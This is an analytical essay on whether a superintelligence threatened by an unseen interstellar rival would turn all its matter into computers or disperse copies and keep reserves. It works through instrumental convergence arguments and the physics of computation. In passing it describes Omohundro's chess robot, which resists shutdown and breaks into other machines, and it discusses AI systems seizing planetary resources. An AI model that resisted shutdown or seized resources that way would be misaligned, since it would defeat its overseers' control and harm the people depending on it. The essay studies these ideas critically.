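# Turning all available matter into computers as a defence against an interstellar rival: added computation versus dispersal

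## The question and the argument for converting everything

Full conversion is a hypothetical policy in which an agent turns all the matter it controls into computing hardware and the power supply that runs it. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly discuss it as something a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people at almost every mental task) might do to a planet or a whole planetary system. Defence is one of the reasons they give. A rival, meaning an independent agent with conflicting goals, may exist around another star or in another galaxy, and the first agent has no quick way to find out. If the first agent expects to beat its enemies by outthinking them, it will want as much computing power as it can get.

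The competing policy is to disperse and keep a reserve. The agent places copies of itself and its industry so far apart that one attack is unlikely to destroy them all, and it saves some matter and energy for later use as fuel, shielding, spare parts or weapons. Both policies draw on the same stock, so a ton of asteroid made into processors is unavailable for a colony ship. Full conversion is the extreme allocation, leaving nothing for other uses. Any agent able to take planets apart would face this choice, whether it is a machine or a civilisation.

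Light delay is the time a signal travelling at the speed of light takes to cross a distance. It is about 4 years between the Sun and the nearest other star, and about 2.5 million years between here and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Sending a question and receiving the answer takes twice as long. If a rival in Andromeda began taking stars apart a million years ago, no telescope here will detect it for another 1.5 million years.

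### Computronium, starlight and expected value

Matter fully converted into computers is usually called computronium, or computing substrate. *Computronium* (JoshuaFox, 2012) defines it as the arrangement of matter that makes the best possible computing device for that amount of matter. Nobody has built any, and the term refers to a limit set by physics, whatever that limit turns out to be.

Computers also need power, and in a planetary system nearly all of it comes from the star. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A Dyson swarm, a large number of orbiting collectors, would catch most of the rest, which is why full conversion of a planetary system usually means taking planets apart and spreading the material around the star. The Kardashev scale, which the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, sorts civilisations by the power they use: roughly a planet's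 worth for Type I, the output of a star for Type II (about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts for the Sun) and that of a galaxy for Type III. An agent that has rebuilt one planetary system is at about Type II, and a rival around the nearest star might well be too. A rival that had filled Andromeda would be Type III, with hundreds of billions of stars, and converting the last few percent of one planetary system would make almost no difference to how the two compared in resources.

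Because so much is unknown, the agent has to compare policies by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose that everything the agent could still achieve is worth 100, and that an attack has a 1% chance of wiping it out. The threat lowers expected value by 1, so the agent should give up as much as 1 to remove it, but not 2. Under this rule a small chance of an enormous loss can justify using a lot of resources, which is why the agent has to consider a rival that nobody has ever seen.

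### Goals that help with other goals

On the standard account, an agent with an unrelated goal would still care about computers and rivals because some aims are instrumentally useful, meaning that they help with almost any final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) called the resulting tendencies drives and expected them in every sufficiently advanced AI unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play without power, and it breaks into other machines to use their capacity. Space, time, free energy and matter are also useful to it, as they are for nearly any other goal.

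The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These include survival, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

None of this favours building more computers over spreading copies. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, derives dispersal from the same drive to self-protection. Damage is usually local, so a system has reason to store its data in many places and spread its copies through space. He also proposes a resource balance principle, under which each part of a system should receive resources until one more unit would add as much expected utility there as anywhere else.

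Bostrom, too, lists computers alongside backup systems and perimeter defences as things that could use more than a planet's worth of material. He argues that once self-replicating probes make new resources easy to obtain, even an agent that cares only about its home planet would go on harvesting the cosmos. It could use the surplus to improve its plans and strengthen its defences, even if each further safeguard added much less than the one before. This is an argument for acquiring matter without limit, but it leaves open how much of that matter should become processors. Bostrom also warns that if a superintelligence is unsure whether others exist, as the one considered here is, strategic considerations complicate all such reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

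Bostrom is more guarded about intelligence in particular than many of his readers are. Thinking uses resources, and an agent may do better with less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom predicts that an agent will place a very high value on cognitive enhancement in one special situation, where its goals are more or less unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape everything within reach. An agent with an established rival four light-years away may have missed that chance.

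An agent also may not pursue everything that would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims, one about which things would promote many goals and another about what agents will actually pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also distinguishes how far agents pursue such things, since most people pursue some money but very few pursue control of the world. Thorstad is criticising the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, but the same distinctions apply to converting all matter into computers. It is easy to believe that a threatened agent would build more computers, but full conversion requires that it would build nothing else.

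Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and thinks it best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But he argues that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The choice between one huge computer and a hundred distant colonies seems to be an example, since each gives the agent abilities that the other lacks.

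### The argument of 2023

The most explicit case for converting all available matter into computers is a LessWrong post, *Prediction*, whose full title includes the claim that any uncontrollable AI "will turn earth into a giant computer". It appeared in or shortly before April 2023. Its author is probably Karl von Wendt, because he co-wrote *Paths to failure* (O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, 25 April 2023), a group post that links to *Prediction* and repeats its passage on rival AIs almost word for word.

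The post takes as its example the squiggle maximizer, a stock figure in writing on AI risk, which has the sole goal of making as many copies as possible of some worthless shape. In the usual story it turns the Earth into squiggles at once. The author thinks a capable one would see that this is a poor plan. The Earth is a speck next to the matter it could reach, there might be some way past the speed of light or even a way to create new universes full of squiggles, and another superintelligence might be out there, ready to thwart the whole project. It should get smarter first. Set out as premises, with the rival put first, the argument goes like this:

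1. The agent can never be completely certain that no other superintelligence exists, on its own planet or anywhere else in the universe.
2. In a conflict between such agents the more intelligent one wins, because it can acquire any knowledge or skill that the other has.
3. More computing power, along with better code, makes an agent more intelligent, and intelligence has no absolute upper limit.
4. When a goal has no deadline, delay costs little, while an early start risks wasting resources on a bad plan and losing to a cleverer rival.
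5. The agent should therefore keep increasing its intelligence until a further increase would lower its chance of achieving the goal as fully as possible in the time left.

The author thinks the stopping point could be millions or even billions of years away. A squiggle maximizer would probably make no squiggles for a very long time, and the same would be true of an agent pursuing any other goal without a deadline.

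Whether the stopping rule is right depends on how it is read. Taken literally, it requires the agent to keep building computers for as long as they do any good at all, which would be sensible if the matter had no other use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that turning another 1% of the agent's matter into processors would raise its chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, while using that matter for a colony around another star would raise it by a full point. Building the computers would then be a mistake, even though they do some good. On a more generous reading, the agent also counts what it gives up when it builds another computer. The rule then agrees with Omohundro's resource balance principle and is surely right, but finding the stopping point requires comparing the alternatives. The post compares computers only with squiggles, not with distant copies or a reserve.

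The author also rejects the idea that rival AIs might do better by cooperating. Humans cooperate because each has skills that the others cannot easily acquire. If computing power is the only advantage that matters, an AI gains nothing by leaving any of it to an AI with different goals, so whichever pulls ahead will take the others' resources and pull further ahead, until one remains. O'Connell and colleagues state the condition more carefully: cooperation breaks down if the players' intelligence is effectively unbounded and grows at different speeds. Both versions of the argument fit AIs that share a planet, where the leader can seize a competitor's data centres within a week of pulling ahead. Between stars, the leader learns of its lead at least four years late and needs even longer to reach its rival's resources. Reaching Andromeda would take millions of years, during which the rival there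 may also have grown.

### Heat, rook odds, faults and discounting

The comments under the post contain four objections that matter here, and the author answered all of them.

A commenter objected that a planet is a bad shape for a computer because a sphere has the least surface for its volume and so sheds heat badly. The unused rock beneath the processors would make the problem worse, and the commenter suggested using asteroid material in orbit around the Sun instead. The author replied that he had meant only the Earth's surface, that the machine could run on the planet's internal heat and radiate the waste into space, and that a Dyson sphere might be best in the long run. Internal heat is an odd choice of power source, because the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior is several thousand times weaker than the sunlight that reaches the planet. The commenter's objection concerns the computer's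 design and does not affect the reasons for building it.

Another reader argued that however intelligent an AI is, it will not beat a human chess master if it starts with a large enough handicap, such as a missing rook. He concluded that the usefulness of intelligence has a limit, though a very high one, and that the Earth is more likely to end up as a giant factory. The author answered that some tasks have no ceiling, since more computing power always gives more digits of pi or a better prediction of the future. The commenter suggested that an agent with a simple goal, such as existing for as long as possible, would soon have researched practically everything relevant to it. The author replied by returning to the possibility of a rival, arguing that until the agent can rule one out with complete certainty, more intelligence still brings extra expected utility.

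The two sides are arguing about slightly different things. An activity can have no upper limit and still yield almost nothing per unit of effort, and computing the trillionth digit of pi would not help a chess player make up for a missing rook. The factory is the more interesting half of the objection because it implies that material strength can outweigh thought. Appealing to a possible rival does not answer that point, since the chance of one may be above zero but too small to justify any preparation, and a large chance might call for factories.

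The commenter also worried that the more computronium there is, the likelier it becomes that some part of it will malfunction and revolt. The author found this interesting and proposed double-checking and redundant capacity, which would mean even more computronium with less risk. Redundancy does reduce the risk if the modules fail independently. If each of a billion modules has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Grouping them in threes and letting each trio act only on a majority vote lowers the chance that any trio goes wrong to about one in a billion, but uses two thirds of the capacity. It doesn't protect against a design flaw that all the modules share, because they would all vote the same wrong way. The matter used for checking also no longer makes the agent smarter, so the author has in effect conceded that some of the matter should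 go to protection.

The last objection is that an agent may discount the future, meaning that it values a benefit less the later it arrives, and so might not put off making squiggles for a million years. The author accepted that his argument may then fail in some cases, but he thought a universe of squiggles is better than an Earth of squiggles by such a huge factor that waiting "at least for a while" would be justified even with a steep discount.

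If the agent discounts at a rate $r$ per year, waiting $T$ years for a payoff $G$ times as large is worthwhile only when $G e^{-rT} > 1$, which means $T < \ln G / r$. The ordinary matter in the observable universe outweighs the Earth by a factor of very roughly $10^{28}$, whose natural logarithm is about 64. At 1% a year, the agent should therefore wait at most about 6,400 years. That is long enough to reach nearby stars but far too short to reach Andromeda, which would require a rate below about 0.0026% a year. The true limit is even shorter, because the agent could not collect all that matter in 6,400 years and the real factor is therefore smaller. Discounting also removes most of the reason to fear anything a rival in Andromeda might start doing now, though not the reason to fear an attack that is already on its way.

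Bostrom argues that discounting the future would not make an agent eventually stop expanding, because it reduces the present value of the resources spent on a probe launched in 100 million years by the same factor as the present value of what the probe will gather. This works because the spending and the return are fairly close together in time. The squiggle maximizer spends resources now and benefits much later, so the argument does not apply to it.

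### Survival against computation

The anonymous blog essay *General AI* (September 2017) challenges the argument by asking why anyone expects a superintelligence to maximise computation. The writer had just come across a paper suggesting that alien civilisations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool so they can compute more efficiently. The writer suspects that such ideas come from the culture of programmers, who grew up with Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, and took it for the direction of history.

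The essay argues instead that selection will shape the far future. Whatever still exists then will descend from things that were good at copying themselves, and computation will persist only so far as it helps with copying and survival. Even a superintelligent machine could not foresee all the effects of its actions on its survival or its computing. The essay speculates that a sudden leap in machine intelligence would end in grey goo, a runaway mass of tiny self-replicating machines, and that explorers of the galaxy would more likely find simple, prolific survivors, a sort of machine algae, than alien minds interested in philosophy.

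This is a suspicion, and the essay offers no proof of it. Selection needs a population of replicators that vary, but the 2023 post assumes one agent with firm control over its copies. An agent that guards its goals as carefully as Omohundro and Bostrom expect might keep the variation close to zero, though control gets harder when the copies are light-years apart. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence decides conflicts. A rival that spreads like algae has no plans to predict and no leaders to deceive. It arrives in large numbers, and an agent that has put everything into computation may lack the means to burn it off.

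### Conversion as a goal and conversion as a defence

Some agents would convert all available matter into computers even without a rival. JoshuaFox gives the example of an AI that wants only to solve a mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Computation is that AI's purpose, so computronium is the obvious thing for it to make. The same is true of Bostrom's agent that calculates the decimals of pi. If either agent turned its planetary system into processors, that would not be evidence about whether conversion works as a defence. The threat of a rival gives even these agents a reason to hold some resources back, since a pi calculator that loses its only machine in year 1,000 produces fewer digits than one that ran a little slower and kept a spare around another star.

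For every other agent, conversion is an investment that has to pay off in something else. JoshuaFox attaches the proper condition to it: computronium may be worth making as long as it does not take up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better in another use. When the goal is to survive a rival, the condition takes a simple form. Let the agent have matter $M$, and let it put $c$ into computers, $d$ into distant copies and $r$ into reserve, so that $c + d + r = M$. Let $S(c, d, r)$ be its chance of survival. Full conversion, with $c = M$ and nothing in the other two, can be the best policy only if the last ton of computers adds at least as much to $S$ as the first ton of copies or of reserve would. (For copies "the first ton" should really be the smallest amount that makes a working colony, set against the same amount of computers.)

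The defensive case for converting everything rests on three claims. The first is that every ton of matter converted, down to the last, adds computation. The second is that this computation makes the defender safer from an enemy that may be 4 light-years away or 2.5 million. The third is that no other use of the same matter would provide more safety.

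## How much computation matter and energy can supply

### The quantum speed limit

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any object can compute, and the limit is proportional to the object's energy. A computing step changes part of the machine from one state to a clearly distinguishable one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to make such a change, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second.

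Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if only its energy limited it. Its energy, by $E = mc^2$, is about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so it can perform at most about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. The computer's design doesn't change this maximum, because dividing the energy among more logic gates slows each gate in proportion. If no other limit applied, each ton of a planet turned into computers would add the same amount of computing power.

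Real machines will fall far short of this rate. To reach it, the kilogram would have to turn entirely into energy, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in $10^{10}$ operations, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd's figure for ordinary solid matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could change about $10^{15}$ times a second, for a total of about $10^{40}$ operations a second.

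### Power and waste heat

A computer built from ordinary matter would normally run out of power long before it ran out of matter, because erasing information takes energy. Resetting a bit to 0 erases its previous value, but under the laws of physics that information can't vanish. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must turn at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy into heat, where $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Ordinary computers constantly erase information, since even an AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one.

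In space a machine can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and a surface of area $A$ at temperature $T$ radiates at most $\sigma A T^4$ watts, where $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ W m$^{-2}$ K$^{-4}$. A Dyson swarm that surrounds the Sun at the Earth's distance and behaves like a complete shell receives $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. It has to radiate the same amount outwards from $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ square metres, or about 1,360 watts per square metre, which requires a temperature of 394 K (121 °C). Erasing a bit at that temperature takes $3.8 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the Sun's entire output can power about $10^{47}$ erasures a second.

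If every operation erased a bit, ten million kilograms of hardware, about the mass of the Eiffel Tower, would use up that whole budget running at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter. The Earth is some 600 million billion times heavier.

Most of the matter in a converted planetary system would therefore serve to collect light and shed heat. A solid planet is bad at this. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates how large a solid ball can be if it cools passively and must stay below 3,600 K, roughly where molecular matter melts. A ball producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, as a dense chip might, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the limit would be about 2 kilometres. Pumping coolant to large radiators helps, but the pipes take up room, and the share of the volume left for processors shrinks as the machine grows.

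### The return on mass

Suppose the agent builds a shell of fixed thickness, so that its area is proportional to its mass $M$, and supplies it with power $P$. The shell has to radiate everything it receives, so $P = \sigma A T^4$ and its temperature is $T = (P/\sigma A)^{1/4}$. The number of bits it can erase each second is then

$$N = \frac{P}{kT\ln 2} = \frac{\sigma^{1/4}}{k \ln 2}\,P^{3/4}A^{1/4} \propto P^{3/4}M^{1/4}.$$

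With a single star as the power source, $P$ is fixed. Extra mass then helps only by making the shell larger and cooler, so that each erasure costs less, and 16 times the mass gives twice the computation. (Making the shell thicker instead of wider would add memory but no erasures.)

The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (AU), would need roughly the mass of the Earth. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, estimates that the solar system contains about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ kilograms of matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium. The table applies the formula to shells with the same mass per square metre as an Earth-mass shell at 1 AU.

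| Matter in the shell | Mass (kg) | Radius (AU) | Temperature (K) | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | $7.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.11 | 1,180 | $3.4 \times 10^{46}$ |
| The Earth | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 | 394 | $1.0 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Everything but the Sun, hydrogen and helium | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 5.3 | 170 | $2.3 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Jupiter | $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ | 18 | 93 | $4.3 \times 10^{47}$ |
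| All the planets | $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ | 21 | 86 | $4.7 \times 10^{47}$ |

The planets together have about 450 times Earth's mass and would give less than five times the computation. The estimates in the last two rows are generous because they count hydrogen and helium as building materials.

So every ton adds some computation, as the case for full conversion requires, but the later tons add very little. An agent that put only half of its matter into the shell would get 84% of the computation that full conversion would provide. With a tenth of its matter it would get 56%, and with nine tenths it would lose only 2.6%.

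Doubling both power $P$ and mass $M$ doubles $N$, so a second shell around a similar star adds as much to $N$ as the first. Doubling the power alone multiplies $N$ by $2^{3/4}$, or about 1.68. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on why advanced aliens might lie dormant until the universe is colder, finds the same three-quarters exponent for a civilisation of fixed size.

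### Small hot shells and very cold ones

Wright reaches the one-quarter power by a more careful route. His formula for a complete shell around a star of luminosity $L$ and surface temperature $T_*$ is

$$r = \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{L}{kT\ln 2}\left[1 - \frac{T}{T_*}\right].$$

The factor in brackets is the efficiency of an ideal heat engine running between the star and the shell, about 93% at the Earth's distance. The $4/3$ is there because light from a glowing surface carries away a third more entropy per unit of energy than in the simple calculation, which allows a third more erasures. Together the two factors raise the total for the Earth-mass shell from $1.0 \times 10^{47}$ to about $1.3 \times 10^{47}$ but barely change the effect of adding mass.

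He favours small, hot Dyson spheres because he assumes that mass takes effort to acquire. If it took none, the best shell would be as large and cold as possible. But computation per gram falls so steeply with size that he expects builders to stop early, at warm shells with efficiencies of some tens of percent. If there are too few satellites to catch most of the starlight, they should orbit as close to the star as they can without melting, because the stronger light outweighs the disadvantage of running hot. Once the swarm uses about 10% of the light, he finds very little further gain per gram.

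For an agent that already owns its planets, the main drawback of using their mass for computation is losing the mass for other purposes. A threatened agent should therefore build the kind of small shell Wright describes if it has good uses for colony ships or shielding, and a large shell otherwise. Wright's result does not show whether the agent has such uses.

Nesting shells around a star doesn't greatly change the amount of computation it can power. In a popular design called the Matrioshka brain, each outer shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that this adds no computation if the computers work at the Landauer limit. The total rise in entropy depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell, so an inner shell just does calculations that the outer one could have done. If the engines are imperfect, inner shells reduce the total computation.

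The exception is a computer so far from the Landauer limit that an operation uses the same amount of energy at any temperature. Successive shells can then reuse the star's energy as it travels outward. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, would extract 3.56 times the star's output. At the thickness used in the table, however, the 10 K shell alone would need about seven times the mass of the Sun. The planets contain enough matter for the three warmest shells, which would extract 2.2 times the star's output. The two warmest would extract 1.5 times the star's output and need only about three Earth masses in total.

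Sandberg had earlier asked which shell would maximise erasures if material were unlimited. He allowed for the cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, which keeps empty space at about 3 K. By his formula, the best shell has twice that temperature and a radius of 629 light-hours. He gives its capacity as $1.2 \times 10^{50}$ erasures a second, but his formula yields about $3.5 \times 10^{48}$, roughly 35 times the capacity of the Earth-mass shell. At the same thickness as that shell, it would need some 60 times the mass of the Sun. He calls it far too large to be practical, and the corrected capacity makes it even less worthwhile.

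### Taking planets apart

An agent can't spread a planet around a star without first lifting it out of its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass $M$ and radius $R$, this takes at least

$$U = \frac{3GM^2}{5R},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this comes to $2.2 \times 10^{32}$ joules. The Sun produces that much in about a week. Jupiter requires $2.1 \times 10^{36}$ joules, or about 170 years of sunlight. The Moon would take between five and six minutes.

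These figures are lower limits. Real planets are denser towards the centre, so taking them apart requires somewhat more energy, and no machinery is perfectly efficient. The agent also cannot use the Sun's whole output until it has a complete set of collectors, so it would have to begin with asteroids and small planets and build up. But even if the energy needed were ten times higher, collecting it would take little time by the standards of an agent that plans over millions of years.

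The energy needed to dismantle a planet rises faster than its mass, so a kilogram of Jupiter takes about 29 times as much energy to lift as a kilogram of the Earth. Energy used for dismantling isn't available for computation. Suppose an agent with an Earth-mass computing shell shuts it down for 170 years to dismantle Jupiter and then has 4.2 times its former computing power. It would make up the lost work in about another 53 years. That would be worthwhile in peacetime, but if an attack arrived in year 100, the computer would be idle and Jupiter only half dismantled.

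### Matter as hardware and matter as fuel

Fusion could supply power in addition to starlight. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ joules, and Jupiter contains enough hydrogen to match the Sun's output for roughly 70 million years. Lifting the hydrogen out would take far less energy than fusing it would release. An agent could therefore escape the one-quarter power scaling for a time by burning part of its matter to run the rest. This still counts as full conversion, which includes the power supply, but some of the matter becomes fuel instead of processors.

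Sandberg and colleagues also separate resources that can power computation from matter that can store or process information, and note that an agent could turn that matter into energy "in a pinch". Whether the matter gives more computation as hardware or as fuel depends on how long the agent expects to need the machine.

Suppose that a kilogram yields $\varepsilon$ joules as fuel. Because $N$ varies as $P^{3/4}M^{1/4}$, burning it adds $\tfrac{3}{4}N\varepsilon/P$ erasures in total, provided that the extra power is small beside the star's. If it becomes part of the shell instead, it adds $\tfrac{1}{4}N/M$ erasures every second for as long as the shell lasts. The two are equal after a time

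$$t = \frac{3\varepsilon M}{P}.$$

For hydrogen and an Earth-mass shell around the Sun, $t$ is about 950,000 years. For a Jupiter-mass shell it is about 300 million years, because each extra kilogram of hardware adds so little computation. If the agent expects its fate to be decided within a million years, it gets more computation from a kilogram of hydrogen by burning it than by building with it.

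The conflict between using matter as fuel and using it as building material is mild as long as fusion is the best available technology. The agent can largely burn hydrogen, which is a good fuel but a poor building material, and build with rock and metal, which are the reverse. The conflict becomes sharp if the agent can turn any matter completely into energy. Sandberg mentions a speculative way to do this, with tiny artificial black holes that swallow matter and radiate its energy. A kilogram of rock would then yield about 140 times as much energy as a kilogram of hydrogen does by fusion, and the break-even time for an Earth-mass shell would be about 130 million years.

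Burning fuel quickly also wastes some of it, because a shell that handles more power runs hotter and each erasure then takes more energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the total number of erasures from a fixed store of energy varies with power $P$ as $P^{-1/4}$, so halving the rate of burning gives 19% more computation. An agent with unlimited time should therefore burn its fuel slowly. If it has a deadline $t_{\max}$, it should spread its fuel over the time it has, and its total computation then grows only as $t_{\max}^{1/4}$. A rival's attack is such a deadline, but the agent doesn't know when it will come.

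### What reversible computing escapes

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer need not erase very much. An operation is reversible if one can work out its input from its output, as with NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps can carry out any computation. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state, which clears its memory without erasing anything. In Lloyd's description, each step draws energy from a battery, and the logic gate returns it afterwards. In principle the steps themselves need not produce any heat, and he reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones.

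Sandberg sketches such a machine, called Zeus. It is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, kept at 4 K. It can radiate only $10^{10}$ watts, about the output of a few large power stations, which limits it to $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ bit erasures a second. Yet it performs up to $10^{49}$ operations a second, a hundred times the number of erasures that the Sun's entire output could power at 394 K, so only about one operation in $4 \times 10^{16}$ can erase a bit.

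Several costs remain:

- The machine has to pay the Landauer price for every blank bit of new memory, as Sandberg and colleagues point out. Keeping intermediate results also takes extra memory, and therefore extra matter.
- Correcting an error is irreversible, because it turns several wrong states into one right one. Heat causes errors at a rate proportional to $e^{-E_b/kT}$, where $E_b$ is the energy barrier that holds a bit in place. With a barrier of $10^{-19}$ joules, which Sandberg gives as typical of molecular bonds, this factor is about $10^{-8}$ at 394 K and $3 \times 10^{-19}$ at 170 K. Cosmic rays and design faults cause errors at any temperature.
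- Information from outside may be impossible to undo, since the outside world doesn't run backwards on request. Sandberg remarks that a very large machine could choose to ignore the outside world. An agent watching for an attack can't.

Speed costs energy too, even without erasure. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* the heat from a reversible circuit falls with the square of its speed, so that running at about 3% of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth. This changes the return on mass. If each kilogram runs at speed $v$ and produces heat in proportion to $v^2$, a total power $P$ allows $v \propto (P/M)^{1/2}$. The number of operations a second is proportional to $Mv$, which is

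$$Mv \propto (PM)^{1/2}.$$

Doubling the computation now takes four times the mass instead of sixteen. This calculation leaves out any further benefit from a cooler shell. If engineers could reduce the heat enough for every part to run at its top speed, power would no longer be a constraint and computation would be proportional to mass.

Reversible computing is therefore the best physical argument for converting more matter. How much it helps depends on technology that nobody has, but computation would plausibly grow as the amount of matter raised to a power between ¼ and 1. An agent that holds back half its matter keeps 84% of its computation if the exponent is ¼, 71% if it is ½ and 50% if it is 1. Holding back a tenth loses between 2.6% and 10%. Even in the most favourable case, each extra ton adds only as much computation as the one before.

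### Cold sites and distant energy

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so computers may work most efficiently far from any star. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, apply this reasoning to the whole Galaxy. Starlight warms solid bodies in interstellar space, but it is weaker towards the Galaxy's edge, so bodies there are colder and can do more computation per joule. They suggest that advanced civilisations will tend to migrate outwards until matter becomes too scarce, and that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence should look in the outer disk.

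Computers can do more with each joule in the colder space away from starlight, but the gain is probably too small to decide where a threatened agent should settle. Ćirković and Bradbury put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at $7 \times 10^{-13}$ ergs per cubic centimetre and that of the cosmic background at $4 \times 10^{-13}$. A perfectly black body exposed to both would reach about 3.5 K, against 2.7 K in the background alone, so leaving the starlight completely would make each joule go about 27% further. The move would make no noticeable difference to a shell that runs at 394 K on its own star's light.

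Moving away from the star altogether makes far more difference. Erasing a bit at 3.5 K takes about a hundredth of the energy it takes at 394 K. But the machine then needs its own fuel supply, and it stays that cold only if it uses very little power for its size. Cold sites therefore suit slow computation and long-term storage, but not an agent that needs as many operations per second as it can get.

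An agent might also bring energy home from elsewhere. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate the most it could collect in a universe whose expansion is speeding up, using self-replicating machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. Only an eighth of the volume within the cosmic horizon (the greatest distance from which a signal sent now could ever arrive) is close enough for the round trip, and the expansion of space stretches the returning light, leaving an eighth of its energy on average. The collector receives at most $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules, about the mass-energy of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Even at the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach, that is enough to process no more than $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits.

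They also consider leaving the computers where the matter is and sending only the results to the centre. This avoids losing energy to the stretching of light, but each machine has a limited time before the expansion cuts it off from the centre, and together they do about a sixth as much computation as the central computer. The comparison is a little uneven, because it measures the central computer's work by the energy needed to process a bit and the scattered machines' work by the quantum speed limit. If the expansion accelerates more strongly than a constant dark energy would make it, the result reverses, and scattered machines could do up to $10^{10}$ times better in one calculated case.

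Such totals build up over many billions of years. Between neighbouring stars the expansion of space plays no part, and the formula for shells applies. An agent that beams the light of ten Sun-like stars to one existing shell gets 5.6 times the computation of one star, while building a shell around each star gives ten times. One shell with ten times the mass and ten times the power would also give ten times, provided that beaming wastes nothing. Concentrating everything in one place therefore does not increase the number of operations, and any advantage has to come from shorter distances between the parts.

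### Light delay inside the machine

Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross a shell with the radius of the Earth's orbit. Sandberg gives 660 seconds as the average delay between distant nodes in such a shell. If the shell's circuits switch once every picosecond ($10^{-12}$ seconds), each part carries out several hundred trillion steps in the time a message takes to arrive from another. In a human brain, signals cross in about the time a nerve cell takes to complete one cycle.

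Adding mass to a shell increases its signal delay faster than its computation. The shell's radius grows with the square root of its mass, so 16 times the mass gives twice the erasures and four times the delay. The Jupiter-mass shell in the table would do about four times as much computation as the Earth-mass one, and a signal would take nearly five hours to travel from one side to the other.

A solid machine has shorter delays, but wiring fills most of its interior. Sandberg assumes that 1% of the connections in his Zeus design are long-range. The number of processing nodes grows with the cube of the radius, and the length of the connections grows with the radius, so the volume of wiring grows roughly with the fourth power of the radius. In Zeus, the wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around it. Converting a whole planet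 into a computer might therefore mean turning nearly all of it into wires.

How much delay matters depends on the work. Testing a million possible weapon designs is easy to divide among a million machines that hardly need to communicate. In other calculations, each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra machines can't speed them up. If only 1% of a calculation has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can finish it at most 100 times faster than one. Lloyd concludes that spread-out computers suit parallel work and compact ones suit serial work.

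Sandberg thinks a large mind could still be a single mind if it were organised as a hierarchy. People pull a hand from a flame before they are aware of the pain, because fast local circuits handle the movement and slower, wider ones follow. A mind the size of a planetary system could work the same way, with quick local modules and a top level that takes hours over each thought. This seems reasonable, and a delay of a quarter of an hour hardly matters in a conflict where news takes four years to arrive.

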